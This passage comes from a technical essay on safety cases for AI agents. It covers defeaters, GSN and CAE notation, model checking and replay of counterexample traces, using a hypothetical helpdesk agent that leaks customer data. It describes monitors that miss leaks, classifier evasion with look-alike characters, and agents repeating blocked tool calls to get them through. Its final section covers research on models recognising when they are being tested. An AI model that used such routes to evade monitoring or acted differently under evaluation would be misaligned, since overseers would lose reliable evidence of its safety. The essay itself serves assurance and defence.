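| A retry after a timeout skips approval. | Rebutting | Eliminated: a retry now sends a new request, and the model checker finds no violation. |
| The agent changes a draft after approval. | Rebutting | Eliminated: any edit now cancels the approval. |
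| Data leaves through log files that a supplier can read. | Rebutting | Open |
| The classifier misses disguised customer data. | Undercutting | Open |
| The abstract model omits something that the mail tool does. | Undercutting | Open |
| The red team tested an older release. | Undermining | Eliminated: version records show release 4. |
| The monitor missed leaks during the red-team exercise. | Undermining | Eliminated: a better monitor, which caught all 20 planted leaks, rechecked every transcript. |

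Confidence in the claim is 4|7, meaning that four of seven doubts have been resolved. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the total of seven than about the three doubts that remain, since these show where the company still has work to do. Whether a repair removes a fault is a separate question.

Even the number of remaining doubts depends on how finely the company divides them. It might replace the general doubt about disguised data with three specific ones, about look-alike characters, numbers written as words, and photographs of documents. The count then becomes 4|9, and the company has five open doubts instead of three, although it understands its agent better than before.

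Goodenough and colleagues say that if a doubt turns out to be justified, the developer can either fix the system or change the claim. In their example, a system sometimes fails at low temperatures, and its developer could limit the claim to use above freezing. The helpdesk company could likewise limit its claim to data sent through the mail tool. The log files would then be irrelevant to that claim, but the supplier could still read them, so the company would have to address them elsewhere in the safety case.

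### Indefeasible belief in Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also want developers to search for defeaters, but they judge the result by a different standard. They consider belief in a claim justified when it is indefeasible, meaning that people have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if people have examined and consciously accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same standard in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) to decide when developers and reviewers can stop.

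They want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. This often requires an extra claim about completeness. For example, the helpdesk company argues over each route by which data can leave, and its argument is deductive only if it has listed every route. Stating that the list is complete as a separate claim lets reviewers challenge it.

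Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the claim about the evidence should be that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. They also separate what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion people draw from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that these figures came only from planes that had survived, and recommended armour where there were few holes. The helpdesk company's archive similarly contains only the leaks that someone noticed, so a route with few recorded leaks may be one where the monitor cannot detect them.

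To judge how much a piece of evidence E supports a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. Two of them are

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Keynes's measure shows how far the evidence has moved the reviewer, which matters because a reviewer can be confident for other reasons. The weak red team finds a leak in only 10% of unsafe agents, so a reviewer who was 95% sure that the agent was safe would still be about 95% sure after a clean result, and almost none of that confidence would come from the test.

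Good's measure shows how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. If C is "the agent is safe", it is the logarithm of the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Using base 10, a clean result from the weak team scores 0.02, and one from the stronger team, which would find a leak in 80% of unsafe agents, scores 0.68. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgments such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers. The measures also give higher scores to evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After a long series of successful tests, another success is unsurprising, so a different kind of evidence, such as code analysis, is likely to add more.

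Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that a defeater can point to any part of the case, and that part counts as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. If the defeater proves correct, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the defeater proves wrong, it stays in the case as a comment for later reviewers who may have the same worry.

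One way to refute a defeater is with another defeater. Suppose a reviewer objects to the helpdesk claim by citing the spurious trace in which approving reply A releases reply B. The company answers that the trace gets stuck when replayed on the real code. This second defeater adds to the argument because it introduces a new fact, which merely denying the objection would not do.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept doubts that cannot be settled, provided that someone makes a conscious decision about each one and records it in the case.

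The main difference between Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation is that Assurance 2.0 supports a claim with a positive argument from the evidence and uses defeaters to test that argument. Bloomfield and colleagues describe eliminative argumentation as a negative argument, which tries to refute every reason why the claim could be false. In Assurance 2.0, a refuted defeater has no bearing on whether the argument holds, though the record of it may make reviewers trust the argument more.

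Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they leave AI systems to other papers. A company can understand its AI agent's mail tool that well, but nobody has that understanding of a large language model. The company could therefore make a positive argument about the mail tool, while its case for the language model might consist largely of doubts it has resolved.

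### Studies of real defeaters

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of literature for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. Many of the published cases they found mentioned none. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven groups:

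- logical fallacies
- faults, human errors and changes in the operating context
- weak or invalid evidence
- missing or faulty requirements
- weaknesses in the system's structure
- deliberate attacks
- uncertainty, including risks that nobody has anticipated

The sample is too small to show how common each group is. It is also little help with attackers, because the group for deliberate attacks has only one subtype, malicious intent, with radio jamming as its example. One of the fallacies they list is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. That record doesn't prove the drone is safe, but it has some value if the flights were independent and typical of future use, because the rule of three would then put the failure rate below about 3%.

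A year later, in *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and designed a standard form. The form records what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer has responded.

One example is a drone that combines radar, a camera and position signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. When the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. It took evasive action too late in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can see from the card that this does nothing about radar clutter, which is also listed there as a cause of the disagreement. According to the card, the remedy is not available on every type of drone. The defeater is still open.

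Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were too vague to use, amounting to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose doubts that are easy to answer so that the case looks robust. They have applied the cards to examples from several fields but have not yet tested them in user studies.

### Doubts that nobody listed

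A company that thinks of only two doubts and eliminates both has a count of 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. The Nimrod safety case could have scored well by this measure, since the people who prepared it missed the key dangers and would not have listed them as doubts.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that nobody can list every hazard either, and that safety engineers still have to decide when they have considered enough. Their method lets reviewers see that decision. It also includes a doubt about the list itself, for example "unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified" in their case for a medical device. But someone still has to judge whether to close that doubt, and the count doesn't help with that.

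Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A red team does much the same job when it attacks an agent. But the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied showed that a red team's success depends heavily on who takes part.

A company that claims its list of doubts is nearly complete therefore has to show that its search would probably have found any serious doubt missing from the list. That requires evidence about the power of its tests and the strength of its attackers, which are the subjects of the statistical and attacker-based views. Eliminative argumentation cannot replace that evidence, but it lets the company record what each test was supposed to rule out.

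### Doubts of unequal weight

Graydon objects that the count treats trivial and serious doubts alike. Suppose test results support a claim about some software. One doubt is that the testers used the wrong version. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it. The second is extremely unlikely, yet eliminating either one has the same effect on the count.

Cohen's ranking avoids this problem because his tests have a fixed order and each includes the earlier ones. Passing three tests is always better than passing two from the same list, though nobody can say by how much. Eliminative argumentation drops both requirements, so a higher count need not mean stronger support. Counts from different arguments cannot be compared either. Goodenough and colleagues themselves show that the same test of the four-block program gives 3|4 if one counts blocks and 1|2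 if one counts paths through the code.

They acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely or important than others. In later work that Graydon quotes, they answer that a sensible developer would not pad the list with trivial defeaters, and that people should focus on the defeaters that remain. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters. In 2016 Graydon knew of no study showing that the benefits of counting defeaters outweighed the errors it could cause.

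The reply about remaining doubts is a good reason to read the list, but it does not justify relying on the number. If the helpdesk company settled every doubt except the one about log files, it would reach 6|7 even though a supplier might be reading customer data every day. Defeater Cards have a field for severity and likelihood, which would let a reviewer see that this doubt matters more than the other six. But the company would fill in that field itself, so the reviewer would also have to check its reasons.

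## How GSN and CAE record a failure

A list of doubts is easier to review if each doubt is linked to the part of the argument it threatens. Standard GSN had no way to draw such links until 2021. According to *ACCESS* (2024), which describes a method for engineering safety-critical systems around their safety cases, core GSN has only two connectors: SupportedBy for support, and InContextOf for context and assumptions.

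A company that used core GSN and found a leak could leave it out of the diagram. It could also repair the fault first and then cite the closed fault report as a solution, so that the leak would appear only as support for the claim it had refuted. Marking the goal "undeveloped" would not help much, because that mark means only that the supporting argument is still to come. It would look the same on a goal nobody had tested and on one the company knew to be false. Engineers were familiar with this problem. *Counter-Evidence*, a chapter of a book on GSN (Spriggs, 2012), suggests strategies for coping with evidence that refutes an argument.

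### Challenges in GSN version 3

SCSC published version 3 of the GSN standard in May 2021. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), SCSC's slides on the changes, links Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases to the new notation for challenges.

A challenge is a dashed line with an open arrowhead. It runs from a goal or solution to any element of the diagram or any link between elements. Engineers often call a goal used this way a counter-goal, and a solution a counter-solution. A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated. The slides show an open challenge, a successful one, and a challenge to a challenge.

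People have to draw the crosses themselves. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files, gives an example in which the author marks each defeated element with a cross by hand. In the second version, new counter-evidence defeats several of the challenges. One challenged element then loses its cross, but two goals keep theirs even though the only challenge to each has failed. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the crosses in a diagram are consistent with each other.

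*OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable version of GSN, has separate labels for "in doubt" and "defeated". The first prompts the developer to check a part of the argument, while the second requires the developer to revise everything connected to it.

Version 3 also added assurance claim points. These are small solid squares on a link, or on an element such as a solution or an assumption, and each refers to a separate argument about how much confidence that link or element deserves. The helpdesk company could put one on the link between its red-team report and the goal about the mail tool. In the separate argument, the company would explain that the team found 18 of 20 planted leaks, and how the team's skill compares with that of likely attackers. In SCSC's insulin pump example, a fragment with six elements has nine assurance claim points. If a company argued every point in full, its confidence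 arguments could be longer than its safety argument.

### Side-claims and defeaters in CAE

In CAE, an argument node can stand between a claim and its evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, in which they allow only five kinds of argument:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.
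- Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning.
- Calculation or proof derives the claim by mathematics or logic.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to the evidence for it.

A side-claim states why the step is justified. Suppose the helpdesk company has shown that its classifier flags every test draft that contains customer data, and wants to claim the same for real drafts. This step is a substitution, and its side-claim is that the test drafts are representative of those the agent writes in use. A reviewer who doubts this can challenge the side-claim without disputing the test results.

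Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often omit side-claims to keep an outline short, and that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. Omitting them is especially risky when the evidence is a search that found no failures, because the company has to use the side-claim to state that the search would probably have found a failure if there had been one.

Basic CAE has no element for recording a doubt, but Assurance 2.0 adds one, called a defeater. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how authors draw Assurance 2.0 cases in ASCE, a program made by Adelard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and treats the top claim as unsupported if any defeater in the case is unresolved.

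### One counterexample at four moments

The model checker's trace for the original helpdesk agent shows how GSN and CAE differ in practice. In the trace, an approval request times out and the retry sends the message without approval. This failure threatens the supporting goal that the mail tool holds every message with customer data until a person approves it. This goal is G2 in GSN and C2 in CAE, and the example assumes that the red-team report is the only evidence for it so far.

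| Moment | GSN version 3 | CAE with defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Trace found | Counter-goal CG1, "A retry can send a message that nobody approved", challenges G2. The trace supports CG1 as a counter-solution. There are no crosses yet. | Defeater D1, with the same wording, points to C2. The trace is evidence for D1. C2 counts as unsupported. |
| Claim defeated | A log of the trace replayed on the real agent joins the trace under CG1. The company puts a cross on G2. | The replay log joins the trace under D1. The company accepts that D1 is correct. |
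| Repair made | The context now names the repaired build. Counter-goal CG2, "A retry sends a new approval request", challenges CG1 but has no support yet. G2 keeps its cross. | The company adds a sub-claim under C2, "No retry sends a message without approval", but has no evidence for it yet. D1 stands. |
| Challenge answered | A second model-checking run and a failed replay of the old trace support CG2. The company moves the cross from G2 to CG1. | The same evidence supports the new sub-claim. A side-claim states that the abstract model covers every way a retry can happen. D1 stays in the case as a comment. |

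GSN and CAE differ most before anyone knows whether the trace is real. In GSN, an open challenge leaves G2 unchanged, so a reader who overlooks the dashed line sees a goal with evidence beneath it. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, C2 loses its support at once. This is safer, but a spurious trace can delay the whole case until someone replays it.

At the second moment, the company also has to decide whether to put a cross on the top goal. A cross on G2 removes part of the top goal's support but doesn't show that the top goal is false. If the replay sent real customer data to an outside address, however, it also refutes the top goal. The company should then draw a second challenge from CG1 to the top goal and put a cross on that goal.

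By the fourth moment, the case contains the fault, the trace and the answer, which core GSN could not have shown. The cross on CG1 could still mislead a reader. The trace described a real fault in the old build, but a spurious trace would have led to the same cross. To tell a repaired fault from a false alarm, the reader needs the replay log and the build number.

A single circle in the diagram also leaves out some of the support that the second model-checking run needs. *PLACIDUS* (2024) gives a GSN fragment that divides an argument from model checking into four goals: the abstract model represents the system, the formal property captures the requirement, the tool found no violation, and the verification procedure is sound. The trace from the original agent defeats the third goal. A log file missing from the abstract model would challenge the first, and a mistranslated property would challenge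 the second. The published fragment leaves the first goal undeveloped, although it may well be the hardest to support for an AI agent.

### Counter-evidence in SACM

Companies that use different tools need a common format for exchanging safety cases. The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, publishes one that works for both GSN and CAE, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM). In SACM, the link from the evidence to the claim has a setting called isCounter, which marks the evidence as counting against the claim. The claim also has a status, which can be "defeated". In an OMG example, evidence E3 has a counter-evidence link to claim G9, and the safety case's author then declares G9 defeated.

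These settings can represent all four moments of the helpdesk example. When the company finds the trace, it adds a counter-evidence link and leaves the claim's status at "asserted". After the replay, it changes the status to "defeated". After the repair, it changes the status to "needsSupport", which OMG defines as requiring further evidence or argument. Once the challenge is answered, the claim returns to "asserted" and the counter-evidence link becomes "defeated".

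The isCounter setting is false by default, as Martin (2019) points out in *Replace "that" with "whether"*, a request to clarify the setting's definition. A program that attaches a failure report to a claim without changing the setting therefore records the failure as support for the claim.

### An adversarial example and a transcript in the same argument

Suppose the company adds the goal "The mail tool holds every draft the classifier flags" under G2. The adversarial example with look-alike digits leaves that goal true but shows that G2 doesn't follow from it. GSN records the example as a counter-solution, with a dashed line pointing to the SupportedBy link between the two goals and a cross on that link. Version 3 treats the links from several supporting elements to one goal as an indivisible step, so the company can't ignore the broken link and rely on the others.

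In CAE, the adversarial example counts against the argument node. If the company has written out the side-claim that the classifier flags every draft with customer data, the example counts more precisely against that side-claim, because it shows the side-claim is false. The example is then an undercutting defeater for the argument and a rebutting defeater for the side-claim.

The red-team transcript comes from the version with a planted leak. The monitor missed that leak, so the transcript casts doubt on the clean report that relied on the same monitor. In GSN, the transcript challenges the solution that refers to the report, and in CAE, the transcript's defeater points to the evidence node. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists only rebuttal and undercutting as kinds of challenge in GSN, but the dashed line that marks a challenge can also point to a solution.

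If testers had instead persuaded the current release to send out a real customer's account number, the transcript would challenge the top goal directly. The type of record doesn't determine which element it challenges, so the company has to work that out for each record.

### Automatic evidence from verification tools

Drawing all this by hand takes time, and the diagram goes out of date whenever the software changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues at the University of York automate part of the work in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026). They start from a safety case in which some of the evidence nodes contain only placeholders, such as "result 1". An engineer writes each requirement in a template of restricted English and adds two labels, one naming the claim that the software meets the requirement and the other naming the claim that a tool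 has verified it. A program translates the requirement into a formal property and passes it to a suitable verification tool. It then uses the labels to find the right placeholder in the safety case and replaces it with the result.

Writing a requirement in the template takes the engineer 5 to 10 minutes. The automatic steps, excluding verification, took less than 0.7 seconds in the largest example. If the robot's software changes but its requirements don't, the program can update the evidence without human help.

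One of the examples is a robot that delivers mail to eight offices and must not run out of power on the way. The requirement is that the probability of running out of power at each office is below 0.5. A model checker confirmed this for every office, searching 643,972 states in about 40 seconds per check, and the program combined the answers into one item of evidence. But the limit applies to each office separately, so these results don't rule out that the robot is more likely than not to run out of power somewhere. A reviewer could accept the evidence but challenge the link between it and the claim that the robot delivers the mail.

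Another example is the high-voltage controller of a painting robot. Its voltage must follow a set value during normal operation, a requirement that would pass vacuously if the controller could never enter that state. Yan and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the state for normal operation must be reachable, and label it as a validation of the first. This second requirement has its own goal in the safety case, so a reviewer can see that someone checked it.

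When a check fails, the program attaches the result "false" to the evidence link instead of "true". It does not import the counterexample trace, so the engineer has to open the verification tool to find out what went wrong. Yan and colleagues plan to add these traces. They also assume that an engineer will review the case before it goes to the certification authority.

This is better than leaving the failure out, but it makes little use of what SACM offers. The result is still linked as supporting evidence, so a reader has to notice the word "false" to see that it counts against the claim. When the engineer repairs the fault and runs the check again, the program deletes the old result before inserting the new one, so the finished safety case contains only "true". Unless someone has saved the earlier version, a reviewer cannot tell that the first check failed, which is the same gap that core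 GSN had. For the helpdesk agent, the program would need to keep the first result as counter-evidence, together with the trace and the build number.

### A claim with no argument node

In the York safety cases, the claim that a tool has verified a requirement rests directly on the tool's result, with no argument in between. The published AI framework that Feakins and colleagues criticise also connects a claim directly to evidence. It comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, who set out how a developer could argue that an AI system lacks the abilities needed to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. For conventional attacks, they break the claim down step by step until they reach test results. Novel attacks are harder to test for, because nobody can list them in advance. The claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks therefore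 rests on three items of evidence:

- evidence that the developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape adequately
- a protocol for revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk
- an emergency protocol for taking the system offline

CAE allows evidence to support a claim directly, because Adelard treats the argument node as optional. GSN also lets a solution support a goal directly. A direct link is reasonable when the claim is that a tool has verified a requirement, because the tool's report is almost the same thing as the claim.

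The evidence supports the claim about novel attacks much less directly. The claim follows only if monitoring would reveal a new kind of attack before it did serious harm, and if the developer would then act on its protocols. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters to these conditions: the harm could come faster than anyone can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a system down. They leave both open, and say that a full safety case should describe how the developer would deal with them.

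Feakins and colleagues are therefore right about this step, though not because every claim needs an argument node. If the template stated the two conditions as side-claims, each defeater would have a precise target, and the developer could see what evidence was missing. An emergency protocol shows that the developer has a plan, but showing that the plan would work in time might require records of shutdown drills, and evidence that the people who can order a shutdown do not lose money by doing so. Goemans and colleagues, however, offer a template and not a finished case, and they use side-claims in most of its other steps.

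### How much a challenge weighs

In a GSN diagram, a challenge based on a replayed trace looks the same as one based on a typing error in the red-team report. The cross also cannot show partial defeat. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own template, where a claim with sufficient support counts as 100% true. They suggest giving each claim a probability and working out the relative importance of the defeaters.

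The Adelard templates include a pattern for revising confidence in a claim to account for defeaters. It combines the initial level of confidence with an estimate of the additional doubt that the defeaters create. A side-claim has to justify the method of combining them, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "very much a research topic". In many cases, they expect people to simply deal with the defeaters until no significant doubt remains.

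*Certus* (2025) describes a separate language for such calculations. It represents confidence with fuzzy sets, which allow a value to belong partly to a category such as "high". A defeater lowers confidence in the claim above it, and can be more or less credible. Before calculating anything, the program checks that the user's formulas follow 12 rules for handling defeaters. The company could use such a language to give the replayed trace far more weight than the typing error, but it would still have to supply the judgments that go into the calculation.

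Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Their Defeater Cards therefore record the assumptions behind the assessment and the reason behind each defeater, which matters most when someone dismisses the defeater. Suppose the helpdesk company rates the doubt about its log files as minor because only one technician at the supplier can read them. If the card records that assumption and the supplier later gives its whole support team access, reviewers will know to reassess the doubt.

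## Whether results from a model or a test carry over to the deployed agent

The helpdesk company replayed the model checker's timeout trace on the real agent before accepting that its claim was false, because a trace from an abstract model can show a failure that the real agent would never produce. It is more dangerous for a search or test to miss a real failure, which can happen because the abstract model leaves out something the deployed agent does, or because the agent behaves differently under test.

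A pass carries over if the abstract model allows everything the real system can do, but this is hard to show for an agent whose next step depends on a language model. Dantas and colleagues found little evidence that would show whether results carry over. Most of the 38 studies they reviewed used fixed or sandboxed tasks, while real deployments are open-ended. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty.

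### Verified protocols that still deadlocked

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) checked protocols for groups of language-model agents with a model checker, then used them in actual runs. A protocol specifies which messages each agent may send to which others, and when each may take a lock, which gives one agent at a time access to a shared resource. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the protocol from a description of the task, in a notation that translates automatically into TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. The model checker then looks for four main faults: two agents holding the same lock, a deadlock in which no agent can act, a lock still held at the end, and an unread message. If it finds one, an AI agent revises the protocol using the counterexample trace.

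Of 48 protocols, 30 (62.5%) passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed the first check, compared with only four of the 16 hard ones. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. In one hard task, seven agents write a survey paper. The checker returned a 97-step trace in which the data analyst finishes its work and stops. The reviewer then sends a researcher's section back for revision, and the researcher waits for new figures that never come. The reviewer and the editor end up waiting too. After two repairs, the checker searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

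To run a verified protocol, Xia and colleagues copy each agent's steps into its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the protocol does not provide for, but it does not check the order of the steps. The researchers compared four arrangements, with 432 runs of GPT-5 mini in each:

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
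| Verified steps in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified steps in the prompt, without the monitor's protocol checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room with no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

About 38 of the 432 monitored runs (8.8%) got stuck, although the checker had found the protocols free of deadlock. Every agent in the abstract model follows its steps exactly, but agents in a real run are only prompted to do so. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that departed from the verified order. The 8.8% figure also counts livelocks, in which agents keep acting without making progress. The checker did not test for livelocks, so some of the stuck runs may not contradict its result. A safety case would need to count deadlocks and livelocks separately.

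To test whether verification itself helped, Xia and colleagues ran verified and unverified protocols for the same 15 tasks under the same monitor, for a total of 270 runs. Deadlock or livelock ended 31.1% of runs with the unverified protocols and 14.1% with the verified ones, which is about 42 and 19 out of 135 if the runs were evenly split. This is good evidence that fixing faults in an abstract model can improve the behaviour of real agents, although 15 tasks is a small sample and repeated runs of one task are not independent.

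A real fault can also show up in a different form from the one the trace predicts. In one of the 15 tasks, the unverified protocol allowed a developer and an automated build process each to hold a lock that the other was waiting for. None of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock, although that result is compatible with a deadlock rate of up to about 28%. The unverified protocol did as well as the verified one when everything else worked, but with two injected faults it achieved 70.8% of its objectives on average, while the verified protocol achieved all of them.

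### Bounds and weakened abstract models

The passes in TraceFix hold only within the bounds that were checked. By default, each message channel could hold at most three messages. Xia and colleagues reran the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven messages, allowing 300 seconds for each search. Four tasks passed at every limit, and the fifth ran out of time at all three.

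According to Xia and colleagues, the tool reports a violation if a channel exceeds its limit. A protocol that passes with a limit of three messages therefore never has a fourth waiting, so it must also pass at five and seven, and those extra passes are weaker support than they look. But if the tool works this way, lowering the limit would not make a successful search any smaller, yet that was one of their remedies for searches that took too long. A reviewer should find out what the abstract model does when a channel is full. If the sender waits, the search leaves out whatever real agents do when messages pile up.

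The other remedy was to simplify the agents' retry behaviour in the model. The running agents kept the full retry behaviour, so the proof covered a simpler protocol than the one in use. Five of the 29 repairs were made because a search had run out of time. In the paired comparison, tasks with such repairs had mixed results, and one showed no benefit from verification.

The helpdesk agent's leak was in its retry routine. If an engineer had removed retries from the test version to speed up the search, that version would have passed while the deployed agent kept leaking.

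### Replaying a trace on the real software

Engineers who check conventional software have a way to tell real counterexamples from false ones. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues studied a highway autopilot's planner, which decides when to change lanes, while Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were still developing it. They used a program to translate more than 1,000 lines of the planner's code into an abstract model, and combined this with a simplified description of traffic that has three straight lanes, one-second time steps and perfect sensors. Other cars may brake, accelerate or change lanes, as long as the automated car could still avoid a crash by braking at once. The engineers checked whether the automated car could ever hit a car in front of it.

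The model checker found two violations. In one, the planner tracks the car directly ahead, which is pulling out of the lane, and ignores a car further on that is braking hard, so the automated car speeds up and crashes. In the other, the automated car moves into the middle lane while another car is merging there from the far side. Either trace could have resulted from the model's simplified traffic, so König and colleagues used a simulator with the full driving software to re-run every counterexample they present. The simulations confirmed both problems.

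The researchers deliberately modeled the other drivers as less courteous than real ones. They preferred false alarms to missed crashes because they could catch a false alarm by replaying its trace in the simulator, whereas a proof of safety produces no trace to replay. After they corrected both faults in a much smaller mock version of the planner, the checker proved that version safe, but they say it is unclear what such a proof means for the real system. The simulator is also a simplification, so a successful replay in it is not an observation of a real car on the road.

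A language-model agent is harder to replay because it may not take the same step each time. One replay is enough for the helpdesk agent's timeout trace, since the testers withhold the approval and ordinary code determines what happens next. The trace in which the agent adds a payment history to an approved draft may need many replays, because it recurs only if the language model makes that edit again. If it does so in 5% of attempts, testers need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the edit at least once.

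A trace can therefore fail to replay for two reasons. If the mail tool blocks a step in the trace, the trace is spurious for that release. If the language model does something else, the failure may still be possible but rare. Testers can tell these cases apart by replacing the language model's output with the step from the trace and checking whether the software allows it.

### Abstract models and checks that start from real runs

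Another way to keep an abstract model close to the agent is to build it from the agent's own logs. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, describe a program that records selected variables at every tool call. It then learns a decision tree that groups similar situations into abstract states. At each branch, the program chooses the question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next, such as whether it has already written a file. It estimates the probability that using tool a in state s leads to state s′ as

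P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

where C counts occurrences in the log. If the helpdesk agent requested approval 1,000 times and received it 990 times, the estimate is 99%. A model checker then calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all the ways in which the agent might choose its tools.

Both figures that the prototype calculates are best cases. Suppose that after a timeout the agent can either ask for approval again, which is safe, or retry the delivery, which leaks. The lowest probability of failure is zero, because the agent might ask again every time. A safety case needs the highest probability of failure, which the prototype does not calculate.

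The program also treats any transition missing from the log as impossible. If none of the 1,000 approval requests in the log had timed out, the learned abstract model would contain no timeouts, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. For the same reason, the design labels a counterexample "unsupported-by-log" if it includes a step that no recorded run took. Koohestani and colleagues use this label to decide which abstract states to refine first, not to guarantee anything about unobserved runs. If a company dismissed these counterexamples as spurious, it would miss any fault that involves a step not yet in the log.

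The prototype was tested on 1,000 generated traces of file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected traces of unusual length and traces with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms about the balance. The refinement step that should reduce these false alarms has not yet been built.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check the recorded trace itself, so they need no abstract model. They write rules in a form of temporal logic and apply them either to a finished run or to the steps so far plus the agent's proposed next tool call. The rule "no send until approve" can be checked in both cases, because the first unapproved send permanently violates it. A rule that every approved message must eventually be sent can be judged only at the end of the run.

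Elkoussy and Perez tested seven AI models on artificial workflows that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Blocking a forbidden call and giving a warning improved compliance for five models, while two strong models did slightly worse. In this setting, an agent could get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments. Such repeats were rare, but a helpdesk agent that can leak by repeating a blocked call does not meet its requirement. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst of the three settings for four models because agents had no chance to recover.

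*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a record designed for replay, using a helpdesk assistant as its example. Each entry in a Message-Action Trace records which agent acted, what it did, what came back, what evidence it relied on, and which rules it passed or broke. One rule requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. The framework then searches for the smallest disturbance that makes an agent break a rule, such as a delayed response or a misleading note in the agent's memory. For each failure, it would store the random seed, the tool outputs and any faults the testers injected, so that engineers could reproduce the failure exactly.

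Stored tool outputs fit only the calls the old release made. If a new release looks up a different customer record, testers have to supply a new response, and the run is no longer an exact replay.

These projects differ greatly in how far their developers have tested them:

| Source | What the tool checks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | An abstract model that an AI model writes | 48 verified protocols and 3,456 runs of agents |
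| König and colleagues | An abstract model extracted from program code | Two faults in an industrial planner, confirmed in simulation |
| Koohestani and colleagues | An abstract model learned from logs | A prototype tried on 2,000 generated traces |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Recorded runs and proposed tool calls | Experiments on seven AI models |
| Paduraru and colleagues | Recorded runs, with replay | A design, with no experiments reported |

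### When an AI model recognises the test

Checking real runs avoids the mismatch between an abstract model and the agent. But if the runs are tests, the AI model may detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 AI models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, using a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results do not show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 comparison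 of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

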